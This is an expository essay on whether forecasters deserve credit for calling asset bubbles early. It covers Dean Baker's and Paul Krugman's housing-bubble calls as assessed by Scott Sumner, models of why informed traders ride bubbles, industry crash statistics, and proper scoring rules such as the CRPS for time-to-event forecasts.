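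Sumner gives Krugman full credit for his prediction, but doubts that anyone could have been confident of it in 2005. TheMoneyIllusion's *Krugman's lucky to be an American* compares the United States with three other countries where house prices had been rising fast. By Sumner's rough figures, prices fell 17% in the United States between 2005 and 2010, but rose 5% in Britain, 30% in New Zealand and 41% in Australia. The same prediction about any of those three countries would not have come true by 2010.

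Sumner returned to the point in *Hindsight is 20-20 (at best)* (TheMoneyIllusion, December 2015), after Krugman called the housing bubble "the most obvious thing I've ever seen". Sumner found that eleven developed countries, including the United States, had similar run-ups in house prices. Prices came back down in five and stayed up in six. He asked how a bubble could have been obvious if the same reasoning would have failed in most of these countries.

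In May 2003, according to TheMoneyIllusion's *What goes up . . . usually stays up*, The Economist predicted that within four years house prices would drop by 10% in America and by 20 to 30% in Australia, Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain. Four years later, American prices were 36% higher. Sumner recalls on Econlib that the magazine still boasted of its foresight in an advertisement after the crash.

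The international record counts most heavily against callers who looked only at how far prices had risen. Baker also looked at rents and empty homes, which differed between countries. *When is a Housing Market Overheated Enough to Threaten Stability?* (Muellbauer, 2012) shows that, among four economies with liberal credit markets, the United States had the largest real fall in house prices since 2006, while Australia and Canada reached new highs. Muellbauer describes American housing supply as generally more elastic, meaning that builders respond more readily when prices rise. A boom in such a market is more likely to end in a glut, so the American call had a better than five in eleven chance of being right. It is hard to say how much better, and Krugman could not use this argument without some adjustment, because he placed the bubble in the areas where building was difficult.

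### Checking the prices

The table compares Sumner's rough estimates with the Case-Shiller index. It starts from the third quarter of 2002 for Baker's first call and the third quarter of 2005 for the later ones. Consumer prices rose by 21% from the third quarter of 2002 to the third quarter of 2010. By the low in early 2012, they had risen by 26%.

| Change in US house prices | Since 2002 call | Since 2005 calls |
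|---|---|---|
| To 2010, Sumner's estimate | +25% | −17% |
| To 2010, index | +8% | −26% |
| To 2010, index after inflation | −11% | −33% |
| To early 2012, index | −2% | −32% |
| To early 2012, index after inflation | −22% | −41% |
| To August 2026, index | about +150% | about +73% |
| To early 2026, index after inflation | about +33% | about 0% |

On this index, prices had fallen further by 2010 than Sumner thought. Real prices were 11% below their level at Baker's first call, so the call succeeded by Sumner's own standard. Sumner therefore judged the call's record on price too harshly. He was also too lenient about its timing, because he quoted the vague sentence from the conclusion and missed the one about the months ahead.

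By the low of 2012, real house prices had fallen 22% since August 2002, the upper end of Baker's forecast. In nominal terms his call only narrowly passes the price test, because prices at the low were less than 2% below their level when he made it. Prices rose 11.5% a year from the call to the peak and then fell 35%, enough to erase 3.9 years of growth at that rate. That is the break-even lead, and Baker made his call about 3.75 years before the peak.

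A margin this small depends on which version of the index one uses. Both versions are set to 100 in early 2000, but the current one, FRED's *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller U.S. National Home Price Index*, is at 143.9 for December 2012, while the old one was at 135.1 for that quarter. If the new version was already that much higher when prices hit their low, and the two still agreed in 2002, then prices bottomed out about 5% above their level at Baker's call, a fall of 17% after inflation. That is still within Baker's range, and the 2005 calls pass comfortably on either version.

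In his Nobel lecture, Fama applied the price test to another early call, *Is There a Bubble in the Housing Market?* (Case and Shiller, 2003), which he dated to July 2003. An index of house prices in twenty cities was 142.99 that month and 134.07 at its low in March 2012, a difference of about 6% (Fama gives 6.7% because he divided by the lower figure). He argued that living in a house for almost nine years was surely worth more than that. Owners do get the use of the house, but they also pay mortgage interest, property tax and repairs, which Fama left out. As in his calculation for shares, he also left out what the owner could have earned by selling and investing the money elsewhere.

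### What defenders of the early call reply

The journalist Matt Yglesias argued in 2015 that Baker had been wrong in 2002, because real house prices had returned to their 2002 level. Baker replied on CEPR's website that anybody could have seen the overvaluation in 2002 without waiting for a crash. He pointed out that prices had risen far more than rents and that a record share of homes was empty. If families had suddenly wanted to spend so much more on housing, he argued, rents would have been rising too. He admitted that the boom had lasted longer than he expected, because he had not imagined that regulators would let lenders issue so many junk mortgages between 2004 and 2006.

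Baker attributed the later recovery to low interest rates that few people had foreseen. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office had projected that ten-year government bonds would yield 5.5% by the time of his reply, which would have meant mortgage rates above 7%. Mortgage rates were actually about 4%. The same monthly payment supports a thirty-year loan 39% larger at 4% than at 7%. Baker compared the situation to an explosion that destroyed half the houses in Washington but left the people unharmed. Prices would soar, he argued, but that would hardly refute someone who had called them high the day before.

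The comparison is sound in principle, because the fundamental value of a house in 2002 depended on what buyers could reasonably expect then. But it is hard to reconcile with Baker's own paper, which called the view that low interest rates explained high house prices "almost certainly wrong". If cheap mortgages could lift prices after 2012, they may also have justified part of the rise before 2002. Baker's best answer is that real rates had hardly fallen by 2002, whereas nearly all of the fall after 2010 was in real rates. That answer depends on how much inflation home buyers expected in 2002, which nobody knows.

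Another of Sumner's readers, "123", defended the early call by changing what it predicted. The reader argued that the price of a house that is 30% overvalued doesn't have to crash. Instead, the annual return could fall short of normal by slightly less than two percentage points for fifteen years, and the owner might never notice. Sumner objected that this defense would protect everyone, because someone who denied in 2006 that there was a bubble could also say that 2021 prices would settle the matter.

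The case for Baker looks stronger if the warnings are judged by their usefulness. By the time Krugman's column appeared, about nine tenths of the price rise between Baker's first paper and the peak had happened. People who bought near the top, or borrowed against the value of their homes, were hurt by increases that came after 2002, and only an early warning could have spared them. Baker had written in 2002 that the collapse would be more painful if the bubble grew further, and he kept warning after that. He sold his own home, and halfway through the boom *The Perils of Predicting Financial Bubbles* (Porter, 2004) quoted him forecasting a loss of $2 trillion to $3 trillion in housing wealth and a downturn worse than the one after the stock-market crash.

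Sumner answered that he had favoured tighter regulation of mortgage lending without being able to predict a bubble, and that he would hate to see governments act on inaccurate bubble calls. He thought higher interest rates in 2002 would have been a mistake. Baker agreed, and in his paper had praised the Federal Reserve's low rates as the right response to the stock-market crash. EPI's *The wrong tool for the right job* likewise argues that only ruinously high interest rates would have deflated the housing boom, and that the Federal Reserve had better tools. So the two men disagreed less about policy than about whether it required believing in a bubble.

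Share prices rose for three more years after Greenspan's 1996 speech about irrational exuberance, so one reader, Edwin A, seems optimistic in thinking that Greenspan might have stopped the boom simply by telling Congress there was a bubble. Regulators could have done more with a warning that described a mechanism. Charles Kindleberger, the historian of financial crises, told The Wall Street Journal in July 2002 that he suspected a housing bubble but was not certain of it. He worried that banks would keep lending more because they could sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that owned or guaranteed nearly $3 trillion of mortgages. He was less sure of a bubble than Baker was, but his warning about credit was more specific.

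### Whether there was a bubble at all

Both sides so far have assumed that prices were too high at some point before 2006, but some economists doubt this or think the excess was small. Mulligan (2010) observed that real residential property values at the end of 2009 were still higher than ten years earlier. He wrote that believers in the bubble might say Shiller was just a little early in predicting further falls, but that fundamentals might instead have justified much of the boom. Real prices then fell by about another 13% to their low in 2012, which favoured the first explanation, but their later rise favoured the second.

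The economist Alex Tabarrok took an intermediate position in 2008. In passages that Econlib reprints, he thought that prices had exceeded fundamentals "sometime around 2004" but would not fall all the way back to their old level. In that case, he wrote, most of the increase was a move to a new equilibrium, with some overshooting. For a while he seemed to be wrong, because real prices at the 2012 low were only about 6% above their early 1997 level. Baker and Merling (2016), in *The Housing Bubble*, describe the real run-up as almost completely reversed. By 2016, however, real prices were 37.7% higher than in 1996, though still 20.1% below their peak. If Tabarrok has the date right, Krugman's claim about value was correct and Baker's first was premature.

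Kevin Erdmann, who writes about housing on the blog Idiosyncratic Whisk, goes further. He thinks national averages misled Baker. Rents in different American cities had been diverging for twenty years, and in his view those differences basically explain the boom in prices. Where a city allows little building, buyers expect rents to keep rising and pay for future rents as well as today's, so prices can rise faster than rents. On this view, the country had too few houses where people wanted to live, and the bust made the shortage worse by stopping construction. He points out that rents rose sharply in 2006 and 2007, after builders had cut back, which would be surprising if the problem had been too many houses.

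An example in Idiosyncratic Whisk (2018) suggests that ordinary houses were not expensive when Baker first wrote. A home that sold for $140,000 in 2002 might have cost $750 a month in mortgage payments, while renting it would have cost $1,000. The mortgage figure leaves out tax and repairs, but with a gap that large, a buyer hardly needed to expect prices to rise.

Erdmann's explanation works less well for the last years of the boom. Baker and Rosnick found that real rents had fallen over the previous year by 2.3% in San Francisco, 1.7% in Boston and 0.9% in Seattle. Buyers there might still have expected rents to rise later, but nobody can observe such expectations, and high enough expectations can justify almost any price. San Francisco Fed (2015) also points to credit. In the mid-2000s, prices rose relative to rents while mortgage debt rose relative to income, and each increase fed the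 other. After 2011, valuations rose less and household debt fell relative to income, so the recovery did not depend on the same kind of borrowing.

*The 2000s Housing Cycle with 2020 Hindsight* (2021), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Adam Guren and Timothy McQuade, seeks to explain the boom, bust and recovery together. It estimates the long-run fundamental value of housing in each city from local incomes, amenities and housing supply. Cities where this value rose most had the largest price growth from 1997 to 2019, but also the biggest booms, deepest busts and strongest rebounds. In the paper's model, an improvement in fundamentals starts the boom, and buyers extrapolate too far from it and push prices too high. When buyers begin to correct their beliefs, prices fall and owners default. Foreclosed houses then add to the supply for sale and push prices below their long-run level. Prices later recover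 towards a higher path than before the boom.

If that account is right, there was a bubble, but much of the price rise that Baker saw in 2002 may have been justified. The 2012 low would also be a poor measure of what houses had been worth, because foreclosures had pushed prices too far down. Baker's prediction would then have narrowly passed the price test partly because of a panic. But he had also predicted the defaults and the strain on the financial system, and he deserves credit for that even if houses were fairly priced when he wrote.

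### How the recovery changed the verdict

Sumner called Baker's first warning neutral in 2010. It looked better when house prices were at their low in 2012. By December 2015 he was calling it "completely incorrect", because house prices were above their 2002 level even after adjusting for inflation. His judgement had changed with prices, although no new facts about 2002 had come to light.

House prices have since recovered from the fall that followed the calls Sumner praised, too. The national index stood at 336.7 in August 2026, according to FRED. Linking the old version of the index to the current one at the end of 2012 puts prices about 73% above their level at the time of Krugman's column. The quarterly figures in Global Property Guide's *United States House Price Index* compound to a real increase of about 58% between the end of 2012 and early 2026, enough to return real prices to their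 level in the third quarter of 2005. Anyone who judged the 2005 calls by today's prices, as Sumner judged Baker's in 2015, would have to conclude that Krugman was wrong in nominal terms and no better than neutral in real terms. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, because prices fell by a third after his forecast.

Almost every bubble call in a growing economy will eventually fail a test that has no closing date. Sumner suggested a remedy in 2010, when he wrote that a bubble call needs some sort of time frame, "say 5 years out." Five years after Baker's first paper, prices were 43% higher, or about 24% higher after inflation. Five years after Krugman's column, they were 26% lower. Sumner's ranking of the two calls holds under that limit, and neither the crash of 2008 to 2012 nor the recovery since then can reverse it. But a five-year limit tests the overvaluation claim and the timing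 claim together. Whether Baker was right that houses were too expensive in 2002 still depends on how one interprets that year's rents, vacancies and interest rates.

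## Why the end of a bubble is hard to date

A forecaster whose crash comes years late can use the off-on-timing defence and say that the prediction was correct, only slow to come true. For bubbles, this defence rests on an unusually good argument, that nobody could have known the date. Economic theory supports part of that argument, and the record of past booms shows roughly how uncertain the date is.

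### A date known to everybody

Suppose everybody knows that a share price will collapse on 1 June. They will all try to sell on 31 May, so the price will collapse a day early. Traders can foresee that too, so they will sell on 30 May, and the same reasoning moves the crash back day by day to the present. Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) gives this backward induction as the usual reason for thinking that a bubble with a known end cannot exist among rational traders. Levin's lecture notes on that paper, also titled *Bubbles and Crashes* (2006), describe a related theorem that rational traders who start from the same beliefs will not sustain a speculative bubble, even if some of them know more than others.

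According to *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000*, a correct warning of a crash is futile if nobody believes it, but if everybody believes it, the resulting panic brings on the crash. Anyone who publishes a date faces this problem.

This argument rules out only a date that enough traders know and act on, and few people who call bubbles can influence that many traders. House prices rose for almost four years after Baker's first warning, so in 2002 he could have named the right quarter without changing it. The argument is also consistent with everybody knowing the probability of a crash, as investors do in a rational bubble. So theory does not prevent a lone forecaster from knowing the date, but it also does not explain why well-informed traders, who have the most to gain from knowing it, so often get it wrong.

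### Why informed traders wait

The Princeton economists Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier built a model in which traders know an asset is overpriced and hold it anyway. The price grows quickly, at first in line with the asset's fundamental value. At some random moment the fundamental value starts growing more slowly, but enthusiastic buyers keep the price rising at the old rate. Professional traders then discover the overpricing one after another. Each knows when she found out, but not whether she was among the first or the last. No single trader has enough money to bring the price down, and the bubble bursts only once a certain share of them have sold. Those who have sold by then keep their gains, and the rest take the loss.

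Each trader therefore weighs another month of growth against the risk of a crash in that month. The measure of that risk is the hazard rate, the chance that a boom ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. She holds her shares as long as

h < (g − r) / b

where h is her estimate of the hazard rate, g is the growth rate of the price, r is the safe interest rate, and b is the part of the price that a crash would wipe out. If the price outgrows safe interest by 15 percentage points a year and 30% of it is bubble, the right-hand side is 0.5 a year, or about 4% a month. A trader who is certain that the share is worth 30% less than its price will still hold it while she puts the chance of a crash next month below 4%.

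Some illustrative numbers show how long this can last. Suppose that the price outgrows safe interest by 20 points a year, and that the justified part of the boom has about a 5% chance of ending in any year. Traders find out over a period of six years, and half of them must sell to burst the bubble. With these numbers, the model's equations give the following:

- Half the traders know about the bubble three years after it begins.
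- Each trader waits about 13 months between finding out and selling.
- The bubble bursts after four years and one month, when it makes up 56% of the price.
- By then 68% of the traders know about it, so 18% know but have not yet sold.

The bubble survives because the traders find out about it at different times. If they all find out within two years instead of six, the bubble bursts after 13 months, when it makes up about 20% of the price. If they all find out at once, they race to sell and it bursts immediately, as Brunnermeier explains in his lecture slides.

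Backward induction fails here because the traders have no common date to count back from. They know that a bubble can reach only a certain age, but not when this one began. In the example, half of them know about the bubble after three years. It would take six years for half of them to know that half know, and the bubble bursts before then.

The two economists think the model fits how hedge fund managers behaved during the internet boom. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for George Soros, knew that technology stocks were overvalued but expected them to keep rising. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, referring to baseball's last inning. He resigned in April 2000.

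A forecaster who looks for a trigger does no better in this model. A date that everybody can see coming, such as Friday 13 April 2001, does not affect when traders sell. But a surprise can end the bubble, even if it carries no information about value, if traders expect one another to sell when they see it. The kind of news that can do this changes with fashion. Trade figures moved the market in the 1980s, and Greenspan's statements did in the late 1990s. If too few traders sell to end the bubble, the sellers learn that it is younger than they had feared and buy their shares back. The crises of 1997 and 1998, which Dye took for the start of the crash he had predicted, may have had that effect.

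Traders in the model can still estimate roughly when the bubble will burst. In the example, a trader who has just discovered the bubble knows that it has at most four years and one month left. Her median estimate is just under two years, and she can be 80% sure it will burst between about four months and just over three and a half years from now. Real traders don't know how fast the news is spreading or how many sellers it takes to burst the bubble, so their ranges ought to be wider.

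### Waiting times at a given hazard rate

When the trader in the example sells, she puts the hazard rate at about 3% a month. If the rate stayed there, a boom would have a 97% chance of surviving each month and a 0.97^n chance of surviving n months. That chance falls to one half after about 23 months, the median wait, and to one in ten only after about 76 months.

At this rate no single month is a good guess, because even the most likely month for the end, which is always the next one, has only a 3% chance. The middle 80% of outcomes fall between the fourth month and the seventy-sixth. About 30% of such booms would last the 39 months from the warnings of December 1996 to the peak of March 2000, and a quarter would last the 45 months from Baker's first call to the peak in house prices. Neither delay should embarrass a forecaster who had expected a wait of about two years.

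A constant hazard rate also means that the median time left in a boom doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. After two years, the median is still another 23 months, so a forecaster who is always warning of the end could say "about two more years" every year without contradiction. This holds only if the hazard rate stays the same as prices climb.

Suppose instead that the hazard rate starts at 3% and rises in proportion to the price, which grows by 2% a month. The median wait falls only to about 19 months, but one boom in ten now lasts beyond 46 months instead of 76. Once the price has doubled, after 35 months, the hazard rate is 6% and the median further wait is about ten months. A forecaster who believes that higher prices make a crash more likely should therefore expect a shorter remaining wait as the boom goes on, and will find a very long delay harder to explain.

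### Crashes after large price rises

The study of industry booms by Greenwood and colleagues gives some evidence on whether the hazard rate rises. They looked at 40 American industries whose stocks had doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points, and also tried lower and higher thresholds. The table gives the share of industries that crashed (fell by at least 40%) within two years, and the constant monthly hazard rate that would produce that share. A further boom is a return at least 40 percentage points above the risk-free return over the same two years.

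| Rise over two years | Cases | Crashed | Implied hazard a month | Boomed further | Two-year return relative to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 0.9% | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 1.8% | 14% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 3.1% | 18% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 5.8% | 10% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 6.5% | 13% | −10% |

On average, an industry had a 14% chance of crashing in any two-year period. After its prices doubled, the chance was almost four times as high, and it kept rising with the size of the run-up. Volatile industries crash more often anyway, but the economists found that a run-up still made a crash much more likely among equally volatile industries.

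These percentages rest on few independent events, because the 21 crashes after a doubling fall into about eight periods. Four of the industries were flagged in 1928 and 1929, and five in 1999 and 2000. The economists therefore repeated the exercise on industries outside the United States. They found 107 run-ups in 31 countries, and 53 of those run-ups ended in a crash. The chance of a crash rose from 36% after a gain of 50% to 67% after a gain of 150%. Many of these booms happened at the same time in several countries, so they are not a fully separate test.

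Fama's claim still holds for average returns. The 40 industries that had doubled returned 7% on average over the next year and 0% over two years, which was no worse than the market. The 21 that crashed lost 42% on average over two years, while the other 19 gained 46%, so the losses and gains almost exactly cancelled out. An investor who sold all 40 and bought other shares would have avoided 21 crashes but missed the gains in most of the other 19, three of which more than doubled again.

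Someone who said that a flagged industry would probably crash was right slightly more than half the time, even though selling it brought no average gain over the market. Fama requires a bubble to have a "predictable strong decline". A doubling in price often meets that definition if it means a much higher risk of a crash, but not if it means a below-average expected return. The market is also a somewhat doubtful benchmark because it did poorly after these booms, returning about 10 percentage points less over two years than government bills. An investor who moved into cash would have done better than one who moved into other shares, although the flagged industries' shortfall against bills is small enough to be due to chance.

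Individual cases are more informative about the timing of a crash than the averages. The wait between meeting the threshold and peaking averaged six months but ranged from zero to 17. Four industries peaked in the month they met the threshold, and 19 of the 21 peaked within a year. Computer hardware took the longest. It met the threshold in March 1999 and rose another 113%, but two years after meeting the threshold it was 32% below its March 1999 level.

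Whether a call looked right after a year depended heavily on when prices peaked. In the nine cases where prices peaked within three months of the flag, they were on average 41% lower a year after it, while in the other twelve they were 22% higher. After two years the difference had mostly gone, with average losses of 49% and 37%. A two-year warning would have been right in both groups, but a one-year warning would often have looked wrong.

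The two-year limit makes the waits look shorter than they were, because a boom that peaked in its third year counts as one that did not crash. Health care stocks met the threshold in April 1978 and rose by more than 65% a year for three years before their first serious fall. Greenwood and colleagues chose the limit so that nobody could flag an industry in 1996 and claim success when it crashed in 2000. Abroad, the average wait was shorter, at 4.1 months, but one German sector met the threshold 23 months before its peak.

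Run-ups were more likely to end in a crash if volatility had increased, if many firms had issued new shares, if the price rise had accelerated, or if newer firms had risen more than older ones. Sales growth did not help to distinguish the American run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. In the abstract of their 2017 working paper, Greenwood and colleagues wrote that some of these features could help investors earn superior returns "by timing the bubble". In the published version, they claim only that the features help to forecast returns, and they still say they cannot call the peak.

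*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) raises a more serious doubt about what a large price rise shows. It extends the industry data to 2024 and adds an older set from 1871 to 1938. The average price path after a boom was roughly flat in both sets, which contained 48 booms in the newer data and 52 in the older. But industries whose prices had doubled within a single year were more likely than usual to boom again, as well as to crash. A steep rise may therefore show only that an industry has become volatile, which would not support the claim that its price is too high.

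The two results are hard to compare because a doubling in one year differs from a doubling in two. The volatility test by Greenwood and colleagues counts against this explanation, as does the falling share of further booms in their table. For the American market as a whole, Goetzmann and colleagues counted 65 months since 1792 in which prices had at least doubled over three years. Within five years, prices doubled again after seven of those months and lost the whole gain after ten. Since neighbouring months mostly describe the same boom, these figures may reflect only one or two episodes and cannot settle the question.

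### What experts believed near the peak

Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders know about the bubble but still miss the date of its end. *Bubble Beliefs*, an October 2025 working paper by Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School and Robin Greenwood, examines what real experts believed as prices peaked. It covers 5,306 episodes in individual American stocks, from 1980 to 2023 according to The Evidence-Based Investor. According to Powell's *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (2026), each stock had doubled in a year, was still rising, and was priced at more than five times its sales or book value, and then fell by at least half within 24 months.

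At the peak, analysts expected these stocks to return 52% on average over the next year, compared with 35% for the market average. Only 7% of their forecasts were negative. Few investors borrowed shares to bet on a fall, partly because borrowing was expensive. The paper's abstract, reprinted in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), reports "only limited presence of skeptics who recognize the bubble".

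This suggests that most experts had not noticed any bubble, which would explain missed dates more simply than a waiting game does. It does not refute Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, which is about traders rather than analysts who publish forecasts for clients. Powell cites earlier research showing that hedge funds bought overvalued technology stocks hoping to sell in time, as the model would predict. Either way, a forecaster who did recognise a bubble could not learn its end date by watching other experts.

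In these episodes, there was also a delay between the peak and the crash. About three quarters of the stocks crashed within a year of their peak, but the others took longer, in some cases 18 months. Even someone who correctly named the month of the peak might have looked wrong for more than a year. A forecast of when a bubble will end should make clear whether it refers to the peak or the crash.

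Fewer than one in ten articles about these stocks used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and Powell argues from this that widespread bubble warnings are reassuring. Klement draws a similar lesson in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*. The figure can't support that conclusion by itself. Every stock in the sample crashed, so it doesn't measure how often crashes follow warnings, which is what an investor wants to know. If the press used such words in only one in fifty articles about booms that did not crash, a warning would be a bad sign. Klement also reports that talk of a bubble in Yahoo intensified about a year before its shares peaked, a lead well within the range that Greenwood and colleagues found for industries.

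Stolborg and Greenwood found one belief that helped predict crashes, which was analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth. When those forecasts were one standard deviation higher, the likelihood of a crash rose from 67% to 75%. This helps predict whether a stock will crash, but not the date of the crash.

### What the excuse covers

Forecasters should not lose credit for missing the month in which a bubble ended. Even a trader who knew every number in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model could not have predicted that month. After prices have doubled, the chance of picking the right month in advance is a few per cent.

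The difficulty of dating a bubble's end does not excuse a forecaster from giving a range of dates, because a range can express that uncertainty. The evidence is also good enough to make the range informative. An ordinary American industry's 14% chance of crashing in two years implies a hazard rate of about 0.6% a month and a median wait of roughly nine years. A forecaster who thinks the rate is 3% a month expects a median wait of about two years. These forecasts are very different, even though neither gives a date. Baker's statement that the process "must eventually come to an end" is compatible with both.

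Forecasters can also make the mistake of giving too narrow a range of dates. If a bubble has a 3% chance of ending each month, the chance that it ends within a year is only 31%, so a forecaster who is confident of a crash within twelve months needs evidence that the monthly chance is much higher. Baker had no such evidence in 2002, when he thought house prices would probably weaken "in the months ahead". Krugman did better in August 2005, because his forecast was for the following spring but included an outer limit of about three years.

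## How to score a forecast that misses the date

Forecasters who name a date, or a range of dates, can earn partial credit for coming close. Meteorologists and medical statisticians have worked out how to calculate that credit, because they also forecast when events such as floods or deaths will happen.

In the simplest method, the forecaster gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a crash in share prices within twelve months. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the crash came in time and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 90% scores 0.01 if the crash comes on the last day of the twelve months and 0.81 if it comes a day later, the same score as if no crash ever came.

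The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who thinks a crash has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from claiming to be certain. But the rule gives no credit for a crash that comes just after the forecast's deadline.

### Scoring every deadline at once

The sudden jump at the deadline disappears if the scorer asks about every possible deadline and adds up the results. This gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

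CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − O(s))² ds

Here s is a deadline, F(s) is the forecast probability that the crash comes by then, and O(s) is 0 for deadlines before the crash and 1 from the crash onwards. The squared difference between F(s) and O(s) is the Brier score for that deadline, and the integral adds these scores over all deadlines. The result is a length of time, which is zero only if the forecaster put all the probability on the true date.

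When a forecast names a single date, the CRPS equals the size of the error. Suppose a forecaster says that prices will crash in month 12, and they crash in month 40. The forecast was right for deadlines before month 12 or after month 40, so those add nothing to the score. For the 28 months in between, the forecaster was certain of a crash that had not happened, and each month adds one point, for a score of 28.

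The table compares this forecast with three others over 120 months. Two of those are exponential distributions, which assume a constant hazard rate. One has a mean wait of 33 months, which corresponds to the rate of 3% a month used earlier for a boom in danger. The other has a mean wait of 159 months, which corresponds to an ordinary American industry's rate of about 0.6% a month.

| Forecast | Crash in month 40 | No crash in 120 months |
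|---|---|---|
| "Month 12" | 28 | 108 |
| Exponential, mean 33 months | 10 | 72 |
| Exponential, mean 159 months | 31 | 13 |
| "No crash" | 80 | 0 |

"Month 12" was wrong by more than two years, but it still scores far better than "no crash" if the crash comes in month 40. If no crash comes, it scores far worse. Suppose these are the only two possible outcomes and the crash has probability p. "Month 12" then has the better expected score if

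28p + 108(1 − p) < 80p

which requires p to be above 67.5%. An early warning with a firm date is therefore a better forecast than a denial only if a crash is fairly likely. The comparison with the ordinary industry's risk is much harder on the early caller. "Month 12" beats that forecast by only three points when the crash comes, and needs a crash probability of about 97% to have the better expected score.

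The exponential forecast with a mean of 33 months beats "month 12" in both columns. "Month 12" would have scored better only if the crash had come within about the first 18 months. A forecaster who believes in a hazard rate of 3% a month also has no reason to give only a single date. Under that belief, the expected score is about 16 for stating the whole distribution, 22 for naming the median (month 23), and 24 for naming month 12.

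### Calls without a date

This method cannot score an undated call because the call gives no probability for any deadline. "Prices will eventually crash" could mean month 40, which would score 0, or month 200, which would score 80 over this horizon. The scorer would have to choose a date for the forecaster and would then be grading that choice.

Vague dates cause a milder version of the same problem. Baker used the phrase "in the months ahead" about 45 months before house prices peaked. The error is 39 months if "months" means six, and 33 if it means twelve. Krugman's forecast of a burst the next spring needs much less interpretation, and its error is close to zero if the peak counts as the burst.

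### Crashes that have not happened yet

People often want to judge a bubble call while prices are still rising. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) explain how to do this in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where flood forecasts raise the same problem because each covers seven days and the river usually stays below the flood level in that time. They stop the integral at a fixed horizon for every forecast, whether or not the event has happened by then. The score is still proper for the period before the horizon. It also works for a forecaster who thinks a crash may never come, because F(s) can stay below 1 for ever.

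If 24 months pass without a crash, the "month 12" forecast has lost 12 points, the exponential forecast with a mean of 33 months has lost 2.5, and the "no crash" forecast has lost none. "Month 12" then loses another point for every further month without a crash. The defence that a forecaster was only off on timing is therefore partly right under this score. A late crash stops the losses, but the forecaster does not get back the points already lost.

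Scoring only the forecasts whose event has already happened, as journalists do when they look for successful forecasters after a crash, can favor people who habitually predict events too early. Taggart and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated products that lasted six months on average. Two simulated forecasters had the same information, but Hannah used it correctly while Penny predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those alone, Penny scored 0.24 and Hannah 0.32, where lower is better. When all 10,000 products were counted, with a horizon of six months, Hannah did better, scoring 0.23 to Penny's 0.28.

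Specialists have made a related mistake. *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) adapted the CRPS to score predictions of how long patients will live when many of them are still alive, and described the new version as proper. In the simulation, it too ranked Penny above Hannah. If the event has happened, this version penalizes all the probability the forecaster put on later dates, however distant, but if it has not, the score ignores dates after the last observation. Forecasters can therefore improve their scores by predicting early dates.

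*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) deals with cases observed for different lengths of time, as happens when bubble calls from different years are judged on the same day. Its proof assumes that, given the known facts about a case, when observation ends is independent of when the event happens. A review of old bubble calls breaks this assumption if it was written because the market had just crashed.

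The choice of horizon can change the ranking. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who predicted failures too late beat a less informed but unbiased forecaster over six months but lost over twelve months. In the worked example, with a crash in month 40 and a horizon of 48 months, "no crash" scores 8 and "month 12" still scores 28. "Month 12" ranks ahead only if the horizon is longer than 68 months. Anyone who picks the horizon after the crash can therefore pick the winner, so the horizon has to be fixed when the forecast is made.

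Forecasters who don't want to state a whole distribution can give a median or a range, which can also be scored before the event happens. An average date can't be scored that early, because it depends on how late the forecaster thinks the event could come. Two people might agree on the chance of a crash in each of the next 120 months, while one expects any later crash in year 11 and the other in year 50. Their average dates would be far apart, but nothing that happened in those 120 months could show who was right.

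### How much two years matter

The CRPS gives a two-year error the same score whether the true wait was three years or thirty. For some purposes the proportion matters more. Avati and colleagues suggest a second measure, based on ratios, that runs from 0 to 1 (best). For a single named date, it equals the shorter wait divided by the longer one. A forecast of month 12 for a crash in month 40 scores 0.30, while a forecast of month 120 for a crash in month 148 scores 0.81, although both are 28 months early.

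Taggart and colleagues allow the scorer to give each deadline its own weight, so a scorer can count only the deadlines that matter for a given purpose. A fund manager whose clients will leave after three bad years might count only the first 36 months. If the crash comes in month 40, the forecast "month 12" then scores 24 and "no crash" scores 0. A bank regulator planning for the whole ten years would count all 120 months and get the original scores of 28 and 80. Both sets of scores are correct for their purposes, though neither measures how far prices fell.

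### Sornette's formula and its critics

Few people who call bubbles give dates precise enough for any of these scores. The physicist Didier Sornette is an exception. He and his colleagues date the end of a bubble by fitting a formula to past prices:

ln P(t) = A + B(c − t)^m + C(c − t)^m cos[ω ln(c − t) − φ]

P(t) is the price at time t, and c is the date on which the bubble should end. When B is negative and m is between 0 and 1, the first two terms describe a price whose growth rate keeps rising until c. The cosine adds swings that become shorter as c approaches. Fitting the equation determines all seven constants, including c.

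The theory behind the formula is that traders imitate one another. As imitation increases, so does the hazard rate, and prices have to rise faster, as in any rational bubble. In the theory, c is the most probable time for a crash, but the bubble may end earlier, or in a slow decline or a plateau. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of AI stocks, also describes the theory as one of crash risk rather than exact dates. The formula does not include fundamental value, so Sornette's group calls something a bubble because of the shape of its price path, without showing that the price is too high.

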